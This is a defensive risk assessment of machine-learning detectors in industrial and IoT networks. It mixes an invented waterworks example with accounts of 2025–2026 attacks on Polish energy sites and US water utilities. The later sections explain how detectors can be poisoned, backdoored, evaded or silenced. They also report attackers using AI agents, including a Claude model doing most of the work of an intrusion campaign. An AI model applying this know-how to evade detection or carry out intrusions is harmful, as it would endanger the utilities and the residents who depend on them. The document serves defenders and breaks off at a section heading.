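# Risk assessment for machine-learning detectors in critical infrastructure and IoT networks

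## What is a learned detector at the edge, and what depends on it?

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, such as waterworks pumps, substation breakers and railway signals. A fault in OT can make that equipment move, whereas a fault in an office computer usually loses money or exposes private data. The Internet of Things (IoT) is a looser term for instruments and everyday objects with a network connection, such as smart meters, cameras and leak sensors on water mains.

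Critical infrastructure and IoT networks increasingly overlap. Robert M. Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, gives a rough chronology in the World Economic Forum's *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026): digital controls replaced mechanical ones over the past 40 years, isolated control networks joined internet-style networks over the past 30, and IoT devices were added over the past 20. Suraj Raghupathy, writing in the journal of the security association ISSA in late 2025, cites a 2024 Verizon figure that nearly 95% of critical infrastructure organisations use IoT devices.

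An edge device is a gateway, controller, camera or sensor that processes data near the equipment it serves instead of in a distant data centre. A learned detector is a machine-learning model trained to flag intrusions, faults or dangerous conditions, and some edge devices now run small ones. Raghuwanshi, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) point out in *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* that a device analysing its own readings sends less data over the air, keeps that data private and does not need a constant connection. For example, a detector at a remote pumping station can still monitor the pump when the station loses its phone link.

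### An invented waterworks

In a hypothetical small waterworks, a pump fills a reservoir under the control of a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment according to a fixed program. The PLC starts the pump when the water level falls to 3.0 metres and stops it when the level reaches 4.0 metres. The level rises about 1 centimetre a minute while the pump runs. While the pump is off, customers' use lowers the level by about half a centimetre a minute.

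The gateway that connects the station to the utility's control room runs two learned detectors. The network detector reads the traffic between the controller, the gateway and the outside world. The process detector reads the water level and the state of the pump. The gateway also carries the alarm to the operator.

The pump also has a float switch, wired straight into its power circuit, that cuts the pump if the water reaches 4.5 metres. The switch has no software and no network connection. If the controller fails to stop the pump at 4.0 metres, the float switch should act about 50 minutes later. If that fails too, the reservoir spills after another 30 minutes, when the water reaches 4.8 metres.

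The gateway runs both detectors and is the only route by which their warnings reach a person. If it fails, the control room receives no alarms, just as when nothing is wrong. The float switch does not depend on the gateway.

### Where the models sit

Engineers commonly describe such networks with the Purdue model, which stacks devices in levels from the physical process up to the business offices. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives example uses of AI at each level. The table below lists one example from each level, along with the parts of the waterworks at that level.

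| Purdue level | What sits there | Example of machine learning | In the waterworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and the actuators that move things | Sensor readings that train a predictive model or reveal a large deviation | Level sensor, pump, float switch |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar units | A small, already trained model on the controller that spots local anomalies | The pump's controller |
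| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control software and operators' screens | A model that picks up early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator | Gateway, operator's alarm screen |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and historians (databases of past readings) | Maintenance forecasts from the historian's data | Archive of levels and pump hours |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company-wide systems | Joint analysis of office and OT data to find threats | Billing and planning |

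Language models mostly belong in the bottom row of that table, processing data exported from the plant. Older, smaller predictive models are used at levels 0 to 3, and they are the ones that fit on an edge device.

Real networks often don't separate the levels this neatly. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports research by the security company Forescout, which found that OT devices routinely share network segments with other company equipment. CISA notes that vendors now sell some OT devices with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. A controller that needs this connection is at level 1 on the diagram but depends on a data centre run by another company.

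### Four kinds of detector

A network detector monitors which devices communicate with each other, how often, and with what commands. Machines in a plant tend to repeat the same few exchanges all day, so a laptop that starts sending commands to the pump controller stands out. The detector can catch an intruder before anything physical happens. But it doesn't measure the water itself, and a harmful command sent from a legitimate engineer's account at a normal hour may look like ordinary traffic.

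A process detector works on physical measurements such as level, pressure or voltage. It can detect that the reservoir is filling when it should be emptying, whatever the reason. But a jammed relay and a hostile command may produce identical readings, in which case the detector cannot identify for the operator which one to look for.

Equipment-condition detectors monitor vibration, temperature or motor current to catch wear before a breakdown. They work on a much longer timescale. CISA describes a fictional generator whose owner wants 30 days' warning of failures, and it identifies the risk that the owner replaces parts too early. Raghupathy gives a similar example from transport, a subway with track sensors that monitor the condition of its trains.

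Some detectors run on or near a camera and check its images for a person inside a fenced area, smoke, or a vehicle stuck on a level crossing. The dangerous condition itself is visible in the image, and a delay of a few seconds may matter.

### From measurement to alarm

Suppose the waterworks' controller reports that the pump is off while it is running. The process detector handles one minute of this as follows.

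The level sensor takes a reading every second. Single readings jump about with the ripples, so the gateway gathers 60 of them into a one-minute window. From the window it computes features, meaning a few numbers that summarise it: here the change in level, the reported state of the pump and the time of day. The model has learned from months of ordinary operation how the level behaves for each pump state and hour. With the pump off at this hour it predicts a fall of 0.5 centimetres. The water actually rose by 1.0 centimetre. In ordinary operation the model's predictions miss by about 0.3 centimetres, so the detector scores the window by dividing the present miss by the usual one:

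$$\text{score} = \frac{|1.0 - (-0.5)|}{0.3} = 5$$

Finally, the detector compares the score with a threshold that a person chose. If the threshold is 4, the window counts as an anomaly and the gateway does whatever its owner has set it to do. Other detectors follow much the same sequence of window, features, score, threshold and action, but compute the score differently. Many network detectors, for instance, learn from labelled examples of attacks and produce something like a probability.

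A threshold of 6 would have missed this event, while a threshold of 2 might set off an alarm on a hot evening when everybody waters the garden. Two rates describe this trade-off. The detection rate, often called recall in research papers, is the share of real attacks or faults that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot reduce either.

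Even a low false-positive rate can be a nuisance when real attacks and faults are rare. The reservoir produces 1,440 one-minute windows a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives the operator about ten false alarms a week, from a station that may go years without an attack. CISA therefore asks operators to compare expected false positives with the base rate, the share of all observed events that really are attacks or faults.

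### What the output is for

The gateway can log the score of 5, show it to an operator, or act on it by stopping the pump. The model's detection rate and false-positive rate are the same in all three cases, but the consequences of an error differ greatly.

A false alarm only adds a line to the log. A missed event does more harm, but only later, when engineers investigate why a reservoir overflowed and find nothing recorded for that night.

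Ten false alarms a week take up an operator's attention, and after a few months the operator may stop believing the alarms. Misses do harm because operators rely on the detector. An operator who used to check the level every hour may stop once a detector does it, and will then miss whatever the detector misses. CISA lists this reliance among the known risks, along with the gradual loss of the skills people need to run the equipment by hand.

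If the gateway stops the pump by itself, the same ten false alarms become ten stoppages a week. If one of them comes when the water stands at 3.0 metres and nobody restarts the pump, the town empties the reservoir in ten hours. An automatic stop can also cut the pump within a minute at three in the morning, which no operator could do. But errors then take effect just as fast, and problems in a system that controls equipment directly can grow before the operators know of them.

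The risk therefore depends more on how a detector is used than on the model. A mediocre detector that writes to a log is a mild nuisance, while a very good one that controls the pump can cut off a town's water. Accuracy does make automatic action tolerable, and a false-positive rate of one in a million would make false stops rare. But an accuracy figure can't be judged good or bad without knowing what happens when the detector is wrong, how quickly it happens, and whether there is a backup. In the waterworks, the float switch is the backup for a missed overflow, but the only backup for a false stop is a person noticing it.

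Accounts differ on how far plants have gone towards automatic action. The consultancy Verdantix's *Market Insight* on power grids says utilities are adopting AI for forecasting and planning but largely keeping it out of real-time autonomous control. Lee writes that AI is moving into the control loop and that early adopters already run it in live operations, but he gives no count, and his company sells monitoring for these networks. The two accounts are compatible if the early adopters are few. More worryingly, only 11.9% of respondents to a Takepoint Research survey, published in Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation, so the rest may have a detector in the third category without knowing it.

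### Safety and security

Safety and security mean different things in a plant, and several languages have only one word for both. Safety means that the equipment must not hurt people or damage property, whatever the cause. Security concerns whether outsiders can read, alter or disable information and the systems that hold it.

An intruder who copies the reservoir's level records breaches security without endangering anyone, while a float that sticks with age is a safety problem that involves no intruder. Security and safety problems overlap when an intruder raises the controller's stopping level from 4.0 to 5.0 metres. This disables the normal stop, so only the float switch at 4.5 metres keeps the reservoir from spilling.

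In safety engineering, a safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state when a hazard arises, and a protection layer is one of several safeguards that should each stop an accident by itself. Stopping the pump at high level is a safety function, and the float switch, which does this independently, is a protection layer. It is less clear whether the process detector could ever count as another one, because it runs on a device that an intruder may be able to reach over the network, and it reads the same level sensor as the controller.

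Security and safety goals can also conflict. A security team that suspects an intruder may want to disconnect the gateway at once, but that would also disable the safety alarm.

### What small devices can carry

Edge devices differ in memory by a factor of many thousands. *A Deployment-Aware Feasibility Framework for Machine Learning-Based IoT Intrusion Detection* (Nawasra and Abualkibash, 2026) uses "edge" for boards with 4 to 32 gigabytes of memory that draw 0.9 to 3.4 watts in standard use and 5 to 15 watts in heavier modes. Its gateways have 1 to 16 gigabytes. On microcontrollers, the cheap processors inside sensors and appliances, the whole model has to fit into a few hundred kilobytes. Raghuwanshi and colleagues estimate that about 250 billion microcontrollers are in use.

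The available power limits where a detector can run. A board that draws 3.4 watts around the clock uses about 80 watt-hours a day, more than most laptop batteries hold. That is negligible for a gateway on mains electricity in a pump house but too much for a battery-powered sensor on a pipeline.

Memory limits have eased. Nawasra and Abualkibash rate models from 1 to 5 on computation, memory and delay and take a weighted average, where a low score means an easy fit. At the edge, a simple statistical classifier scores 1.0, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) 3.0 and a convolutional neural network 4.4. They conclude that deep networks belong in the cloud. The scores do not fully support this conclusion, because they are based on illustrative ratings rather than measurements, and the neural network still scores 4.25 in the cloud. The formula uses the same three ratings for every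 location, so the scores rank models by resource demand and depend little on the machine that runs them.

Neural networks can also be made small enough for edge devices. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) compares network detectors for industrial IoT that take up between 4.7 and 39.9 kilobytes, against a usual budget of 250 to 500 kilobytes for small devices. The four models built for that study are small because they use only 16 input features, which may limit what they can detect. *Reliable Federated TinyML Deployment for IoT Security* (2026) instead compressed a larger detector, making it 12.28 times smaller and 74.5% faster on ESP32-class hardware, a family of low-cost wireless microcontrollers, without losing accuracy. In the same work, a steadier training schedule, rather than the compression, raised the share of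 attacks detected from 46.7% to 93.85%.

A model will usually fit on the device, but keeping it current is harder. It needs updates because of drift, the loss of accuracy when the network or process changes after training. Sending an update is easier than installing it. Over a long-range radio link at the 45 kilobits per second that Nawasra and Abualkibash list, a 40-kilobyte model takes about seven seconds to send, though many real links are slower. Some sensors have no battery and run on harvested energy, so the power can fail halfway through writing the update. Raghuwanshi and colleagues discuss ways around this, such as saving progress at checkpoints and using start-up code that survives a half-finished installation. A wired controller has ample power, but a plant may have to wait for a planned shutdown to update it.

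Controllers often stay in place for a decade or two, much longer than a model can be expected to remain accurate without retraining. Older equipment also frequently lacks the computing capacity and standard data formats that a model needs. In Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities*, 32% of utilities named legacy infrastructure as an obstacle to AI, compared with 25% across all industries.

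### How common they are

Nobody seems to have counted learned detectors as such. The surveys count "AI", ask different people, and come out wildly apart.

In Cisco's survey, 62% of utilities reported either broad AI deployment across several sites or mature, scaled deployment in industrial operations. Cisco sells industrial networks, and it polled only firms with revenue above $100 million. In the European Union, Eurostat figures in data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* show that 34% of electricity and utilities companies used at least one AI technology in 2025, against 20% of businesses overall. Those figures include office tools such as text generators. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a survey of 100 professionals, calls AI adoption in the sector "almost nonexistent". An older random sample in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence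 in Drinking Water Operations* found that 12 of 49 large US water utilities had used some form of AI, all of it experimental, manual or partial. Large electricity companies are probably well ahead of waterworks, and much of the remaining gap between the surveys comes from how each one defined AI.

CSDET's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems*, from a group at the US Idaho National Laboratory, sorts grid-control products into four levels, from "traditional" with no AI to "native" with AI inside the core product. The ratings rest on vendors' public claims, which the laboratory has not tested, so they do not establish how much AI a product uses.

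The Takepoint survey comes closest to answering this question. Threat detection was the most common use of AI in OT security, at 33.8%, followed by network monitoring and anomaly detection at 31.5%. The headline figure of 87.7% includes respondents who were only evaluating, piloting or planning to use such tools, and only 7.9% had deployed AI for more than one security function. Two security vendors sponsored the survey, so its figures are more likely to be too high than too low. A reasonable guess is that a third of industrial operators have some learned threat detection and far fewer rely on it heavily.

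Industrial operators already rely considerably on detection tools of all kinds. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 696 practitioners by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Dedicated OT detection platforms caught 38% of the past year's incidents, more than any other method, though the survey does not separate platforms with learned models from those with fixed rules. When a plant can no longer trust its systems, it falls back to simpler automatic or manual operation. Only 15% of respondents said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know.

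## Who attacks these networks, and how do they get in?

Most of the sabotage that governments documented in 2025 and 2026 began at a device exposed to the internet. Often the attacker needed only the manufacturer's default password. Attackers then broke or locked the equipment operators use to monitor and control a plant. So far they have done little lasting physical harm, although in several cases they had enough access to do more.

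### The attackers

State-backed groups are the main suspects in the best documented attacks: Russian groups in Poland, and Iranian ones in the United States.

Hacktivists attack for a political cause and tend to choose easy targets. The Virginia Department of Health, in *Cybersecurity Awareness Month*, passes on a federal warning about pro-Russia groups such as Cyber Army of Russia Reborn and NoName057(16). These groups look for poorly protected remote-desktop connections that are open to the internet. They have broken into water, food and energy systems this way, sometimes causing physical damage.

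Criminals mostly want money, so they usually attack the office network, but these attacks can still stop physical operations. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down its US fuel pipeline after ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, hit its business computers.

A botnet is a group of hijacked devices, such as home routers and cameras, under one operator's control. In 2026, CISA published guidance on China-linked covert networks of compromised devices. An attacker who connects through a hijacked router looks like an ordinary household or business, which weakens any defence that relies on blocking suspicious foreign addresses. Attackers can also add a plant's own cameras and gateways to a botnet.

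### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national incident-response team, describes the attacks in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

Each farm joins the grid at an unstaffed substation. A single device there served as both the firewall and the virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection maintenance staff use to log in remotely. At every site, the VPN login was open to the internet and required only a password. Some of the devices had also contained known security flaws for long periods. CERT Polska could not recover complete logs, so it can't say exactly how the attackers logged in, but it notes that firms in this industry often reuse the same accounts at many sites,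 so a single stolen password may have given access to several farms.

Many of the devices inside still had default passwords. The attackers loaded corrupted software onto the controllers that connect each substation to the grid operator, making them restart endlessly. On another make of controller, they deleted the files. Grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska says the attackers could probably have disrupted generation too, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid. Some operators' computers escaped damage because the attackers failed to guess their password, which differed from the usual one.

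At the large heat plant, the attackers tried to run a wiper, a program that destroys data, across the company's computers, but security software on those computers blocked it. The same software had correctly flagged a likely password theft in the first half of the year, but the alarm did not lead anyone to close off the network, and in July an intruder copied the company's whole database of accounts. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people were behind the summer and winter activity.

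CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes another target that day, a smaller heat and power plant that supplies 50,000 residents. The attackers started from one of the wind farms, where they found a cellular router on a private APN, a closed section of a mobile network that the grid operator used for its own devices. Nobody had configured this private network to keep its devices from contacting one another. From 18 December the attackers searched it and found a controller at the heat plant whose administrator account still had the default password. That controller was also connected to the plant's control network.

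The attackers spent the following week exploring the network. They tried to log in to the plant's firewall and failed, then tried again three days later. On Sunday 21 December they scanned the network for industrial equipment, and on Christmas Day they connected to three of the plant's main controllers. On the morning of the 29th, according to plant staff, they switched controllers to "stop" and set a password that kept the staff from restarting them. The steam turbine and a water treatment unit shut down. Operators reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded saved programs while the attackers were still in the network. No customer lost heat or electricity.

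Maintenance was under way at the time, so the plant first blamed the stoppage on a contractor's mistake. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew of the other attacks. It then needed more than three months to trace the attackers' route, partly because they had wrecked the controller they came in through, and partly because staff had reset the other controllers to factory settings, which erased their logs.

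CERT Polska blames the farm attacks on Static Tundra, a group linked to Russia's FSB security service, as Paganini (2026) reported in *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*. The security companies Dragos and ESET suspect Sandworm, which belongs to Russian military intelligence, according to Rescana's *CERT Polska Report*. The disagreement makes little practical difference to wind farm operators.

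### US water and energy controllers, 2026

The campaign against American infrastructure used a cruder way in but was in some respects more dangerous. The FBI and its partner agencies trace it back to at least March 2026 in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The attackers found controllers in water, energy and local government systems that were open to the internet, and connected to them with the manufacturers' own programming software. They copied the controllers' programs, altered some of them and put false data on operators' screens. Some of the changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe with no warning to the operators. At one site the attackers kept the working parts of the program and added instructions that overrode the safe operating limits.

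In the invented waterworks, the operator's screen could show a comfortable 3.5 metres while the water rose all the way to the float switch.

During the night of 26 to 27 July, attackers disrupted the controls of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* (2026). By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), issued with the Environmental Protection Agency, describes how the attackers changed the network addresses and passwords of controllers so that the owners could no longer see or operate them. Some utilities had flooding, and some lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes.

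The severity of the attacks depended on whether the controller only monitored equipment or also ran it, and on whether staff could take over by hand. In one Minnesota town, the water plant shut down but the water tower kept people supplied (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*). Maple Plain, also in Minnesota, declared a brief state of emergency, and Clayton County, near Atlanta, briefly told residents to boil their water (NPR, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*).

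The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) attributes this suspicion to several US officials. The federal government had not confirmed it by 4 August, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). Minnesota officials have not said how the attackers got in, and the federal warning to utilities did not link the wider activity to Minnesota or to a named group (The Hacker News, 2026). The case against Iran is therefore much stronger for the campaign that began in March than for the late July attacks.

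CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems that attackers targeted in July, SecureWorld reported in *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). NPR puts the number of water and wastewater systems in the United States at more than 150,000. If each of CISA's cases is a separate utility, attackers targeted roughly one in 1,500 utilities in an exceptionally bad month. This average is not much use to any particular utility, because the risk falls mainly on those with exposed equipment. CISA's count also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

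A British case is much less certain. The Telegraph reported in August that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a UK power plant and that it had shut down for four days. Sabin (2026) notes in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* that the type of plant and the devices involved are still unknown.

### The same few weaknesses

Hardly any of these attacks required an unknown flaw. Controllers reachable from the internet come up in nearly every US warning, as do default or weak passwords. The attackers got into the Polish farms through remote access protected only by a password. Unpatched flaws in gateways probably helped in some cases, though CERT Polska could not show that the attackers used them.

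Some owners don't know that they are exposed. CISA warned in July that operators, vendors and installers sometimes fit cellular modems that are never inventoried, and that utilities' usual scans of their own internet addresses miss them. The most common case among the July targets was a controller connected directly to such a modem. An installer who sets up dozens of small utilities the same way also gives them all the same weakness, and the FBI suspects that attackers benefited from this.

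The Polish heat plant's controller was not on the internet, but attackers got in through a private APN. In July 2026 the FBI listed private APNs among the measures that utilities should consider for their modems. About a week later, CERT Polska reported this attack, the first known through a private APN. The FBI's advice can still be sound, because a private APN takes a modem off the open internet. But unless the network's operator also blocks traffic between the devices on it, attackers could get in through any other customer site on that network. CERT Polska recommends that plants trust a private APN no more than the internet if they can't check its configuration.

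This applies to the gateway in the hypothetical waterworks, which needs an outside connection to deliver its alarms. If its modem or VPN login is open and its password is the default, its detectors run on the most exposed machine in the station.

### What AI has changed

US agencies broadly agree that AI has made attacks faster and more numerous but has not given attackers new ways in.

In August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners warned that attackers were using AI to write programs that can read and change the memory of Siemens S7 controllers, a widely used family (*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The attackers disguise these programs as ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies think the attackers are studying particular sites and refining their tools before trying to disrupt anything. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks told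 Sabin that such work used to require either owning a controller to practise on or spending a long time with the manuals.

By November the agencies were dealing with agentic frameworks, in which a language model plans and runs successive stages of an intrusion. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. It found that attackers using these frameworks still use the same methods against the same weaknesses, but reach more organisations and try more routes into each. On 5 December the FBI warned, without naming victims, of AI-enabled campaigns against several infrastructure sectors since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

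People still choose the targets and supervise the tools, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026). The site also shows how hard it is to withdraw such a tool. ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing defences, disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. Between June and late November, 8,427 of its control consoles were found on the open internet, and 7,596 of those first appeared after the removal. Some of the consoles belong to researchers.

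Security experts outside government told Sabin much the same in August. They said AI cuts the time and expertise hackers need to exploit existing weaknesses in these systems, but does not fundamentally change how they break in.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), likewise concludes that AI magnifies the reach and impact of traditional attacks. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, drew on literature, interviews and a multi-day expert meeting. In one example from February 2026, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign. The attacker used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step.

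AI companies report the same change. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers becoming more productive at scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malware. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that what distinguishes the most dangerous users is no longer technical skill but how well they coordinate AI tools. In an operation Anthropic had disclosed earlier, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work by itself against about 30 targets, including chemical manufacturers, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Only some of the intrusions succeeded.

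None of these bodies has published a count showing how much of the rise is due to AI. Still, the finding that AI mainly speeds attacks up matters for small waterworks. They were protected partly because learning their odd old equipment was not worth a skilled attacker's time, and AI reduces the time needed.

More attempts raise the base rate of attacks, which makes any given alarm a little more likely to be real. But faster attacks give detectors less time to catch an intruder. At the smaller Polish plant, eleven days passed between the intruders' first search and the damage, so a network detector would have had several chances to flag them. It would have far fewer if an intruder did the same in an afternoon.

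### Planning an attack and carrying one out

Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that the security company Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests of what ten AI models can do against industrial systems. In 2,520 of these tests, the models received information about a target and had to produce a complete attack plan for a given objective. Three of the ten models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts.

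Three other models that Frenos counted as frontier models scored far lower, between 17.9% and 31.9%. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best foreign one scored 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%. Frenos did not name any of the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the low scores reflect weaker skill or refusals to help with an attack. This matters for the open-weight models because an attacker can often train refusals out of a downloaded copy.

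Frenos sells security to industrial operators and gains from alarming results. Its chief technology officer, Harry Thomas, argued that the test if anything understated the threat to defenders, since the researchers guided the models with a fairly simple setup and a better one might have raised the scores. That is plausible, but the test still measured only the quality of plans on paper.

To carry out a plan, an attacker first needs access to the network, and then has to cope with any equipment that doesn't match the description. After a week of exploration, the attackers in the Polish case still failed to connect to one make of motor drive at the smaller heat plant, most likely because they had the wrong details for it. At the wind and solar farms, their partly automated attack stopped working through a group of devices as soon as it failed on one of them. Frenos gave its models the information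 about the target, but collecting that information is much of the work in a real attack. AI agents can already do this scouting without necessarily setting off alarms, according to Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin, whom Sabin interviewed.

The 90% figure suggests that planning an industrial attack, which used to require rare expertise, is no longer an obstacle for anyone with access to the best models. It does not measure the chance that an attack on a real waterworks would succeed.

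### Has anyone attacked a detector?

The official accounts of the incidents above describe attacks on controllers, routers, firewalls, operators' computers and passwords, but none on a machine-learning detector.

The closest known case to an attacker evading a machine-learning detector in one of these networks is from June 2026 and appears in GAO's assessment. An attacker built a laboratory where several AI agents tested malicious code against different security products, searched published research for new techniques and reported what got through. GAO does not link the case to an infrastructure network, and the products may have relied on fixed rules as well as learned models. It does show an attacker treating evasion as routine, repeatable work.

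Briefly's *Google Says That Scam Tactics Are Evolving Through AI Usage* reports that Google said it had not observed state-backed groups directly attacking frontier models or generative AI products, though companies often try to copy such models by querying them. Google's statement covers large models like those behind chatbots, so it has little bearing on small detectors, such as a 40-kilobyte one in a pump house.

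The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. Many of these sites may have had no learned detector to attack. Where one exists, successful evasion raises no alert, and an investigator would need the detector's inputs and logs to find it afterwards. In Poland, the attackers deliberately destroyed logs and the staff accidentally destroyed more. The incident at the smaller heat plant was nearly recorded as a contractor's error, even though the plant's turbine had stopped.

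### Access that attackers already hold

Attacking a model requires some access to what it reads, learns from or runs on. Attackers in the incidents have had each kind of access, but none is known to have used it against a detector. The right-hand column of the table therefore lists what the access would make possible.

| Access | Who has had it | What it would allow against a learned detector |
|---|---|---|
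| Sending traffic to an exposed device | Anyone on the internet, botnets included | A false-alarm attack, which uses up the defenders' time with harmless inputs |
| A login on a controller | The Iranian-affiliated group in the US; the attackers in Poland | Evasion, through false readings for a process detector that gets its data from that controller |
| Administrator rights on a gateway, router or firewall | The attackers in Poland | Blocking alarms, or copying, replacing or switching off a model that runs on the device |
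| Months inside the network | Intruders at the large Polish heat plant | Poisoning, by altering the data from which a model learns |

Attackers can poison training data without intending to. Intruders were active in the large Polish plant's network from spring 2025, mostly during business hours and partly with standard Windows tools. A network detector trained on that summer's traffic, on the assumption that it was clean, would have learned to treat the intruders' logins as normal.

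An attacker who controls the gateway usually doesn't need to falsify data, because resetting the device silences the detector at once. The Polish attackers reset or wrecked nearly everything they could reach. In the July attacks on US water utilities, the owners lost contact with their controllers, which would leave a process detector with no readings to score. A detector's owner should therefore consider missing data much more likely than cleverly falsified data, and should have the control room treat a gateway that stops sending data as an alarm.

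Attacks on the model make more sense for attackers who want to stay unnoticed. The group that prompted the Siemens warning fits that description, because the NSA believes it is still preparing and it already disguises its programs as monitoring tools. The attackers who disabled alarm logic and falsified operators' screens also tried to avoid notice, and a detector that reads process data would have been their next obstacle.

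## How can the learned detector itself be attacked?

In the laboratory, researchers have fooled learned detectors, copied them and made them raise large numbers of false alarms. Nobody has publicly documented such attacks in a power or water network. They belong to a field called adversarial machine learning, which covers attacks that exploit the way a model learns from data rather than flaws such as a default password or an unpatched router.

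The usual vocabulary for attacks on machine-learning systems comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2026) released a draft of its latest taxonomy of these attacks on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on AI agents. It replaces the older edition's term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" (SI), so "SI" includes ordinary models. The final edition of March 2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), has more on small detectors, with a long part on predictive AI, the kind that classifies or forecasts.

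Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by what the defender loses. An integrity violation makes the model give wrong answers that suit the attacker. An availability breakdown denies users timely, reliable access to the model. A privacy compromise leaks information about the model or its training data. Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker falls in between.

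The taxonomy divides a model's life cycle into training and deployment. In a plant, it helps to separate the targets further into the training data, the trained model file, the device that stores it, the detector's inputs, and the queue of alerts that a person has to read.

### Training data and retraining

Some detectors learn from examples that a person has labeled as attack or harmless, so an attacker who wants to poison the training data may need to get false labels past that person. Many process detectors are easier to poison because they learn from an unlabeled recording of ordinary operation and treat everything in it as normal. An attacker only has to be in the network, or within reach of a sensor, during the recording.

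In the hypothetical waterworks, the process detector's prediction was off by 1.5 centimetres. Its usual error was 0.3 centimetres, so the event scored 5, above the threshold of 4, and raised an alarm. If an intruder had made the level readings fluctuate during the months of training, the usual error might have been 0.5 centimetres. The same event would then have scored 3 and raised no alarm. A worn level sensor could weaken the detector in the same way.

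Indiscriminate poisoning of this sort makes the detector worse at everything, so a careful acceptance test may reveal it. Narrower forms are harder to spot. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer only for a few chosen cases. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to give a wrong answer whenever a hidden pattern appears, and the attacker must control both the training data and the later inputs.

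Each retraining gives an attacker another chance to corrupt the detector. A plant has to retrain because of drift, and it will usually do so on recent data, which an undiscovered intruder could have influenced.

Some detectors use federated learning, in which many devices each train on their own data and send only model updates to a central server. One hijacked camera can send corrupted updates to the shared model. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning and find it mostly in federated learning and in attacks through suppliers.

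The evidence that poisoning works is fairly strong. The earliest targets were security tools. In 2006 researchers poisoned a system that wrote signatures for computer worms, and in 2008 they poisoned a spam filter. Later researchers poisoned malware classifiers and a detector of unusual network traffic. These experiments show what someone who controls the training data can do, but they are much weaker evidence of how often an attacker in a plant would get that control or bother to use it.

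### Model files and suppliers

A utility that buys a detector also relies on whoever trained it, the software libraries inside it and the channel that delivers updates. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker who controls the source code, including an open-source library, can insert a backdoor without touching the buyer's data. Outsourced training carries the same risk.

The buyer's own tests offer little protection against a backdoor, because a sabotaged model scores as well as a clean one if the hidden pattern that triggers the backdoor never occurs in the test data. If a supplier ships the same sabotaged model to 200 pumping stations, all 200 have the backdoor.

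Attackers can also tamper with the hardware that a detector runs on. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports a warning that an attacker who compromises any one of an AI system's many hardware components could change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers. The warning is about what is possible and is not specific to small edge devices. The main reason to worry about suppliers is the number of sites that one successful attack would reach.

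### The device that stores the model

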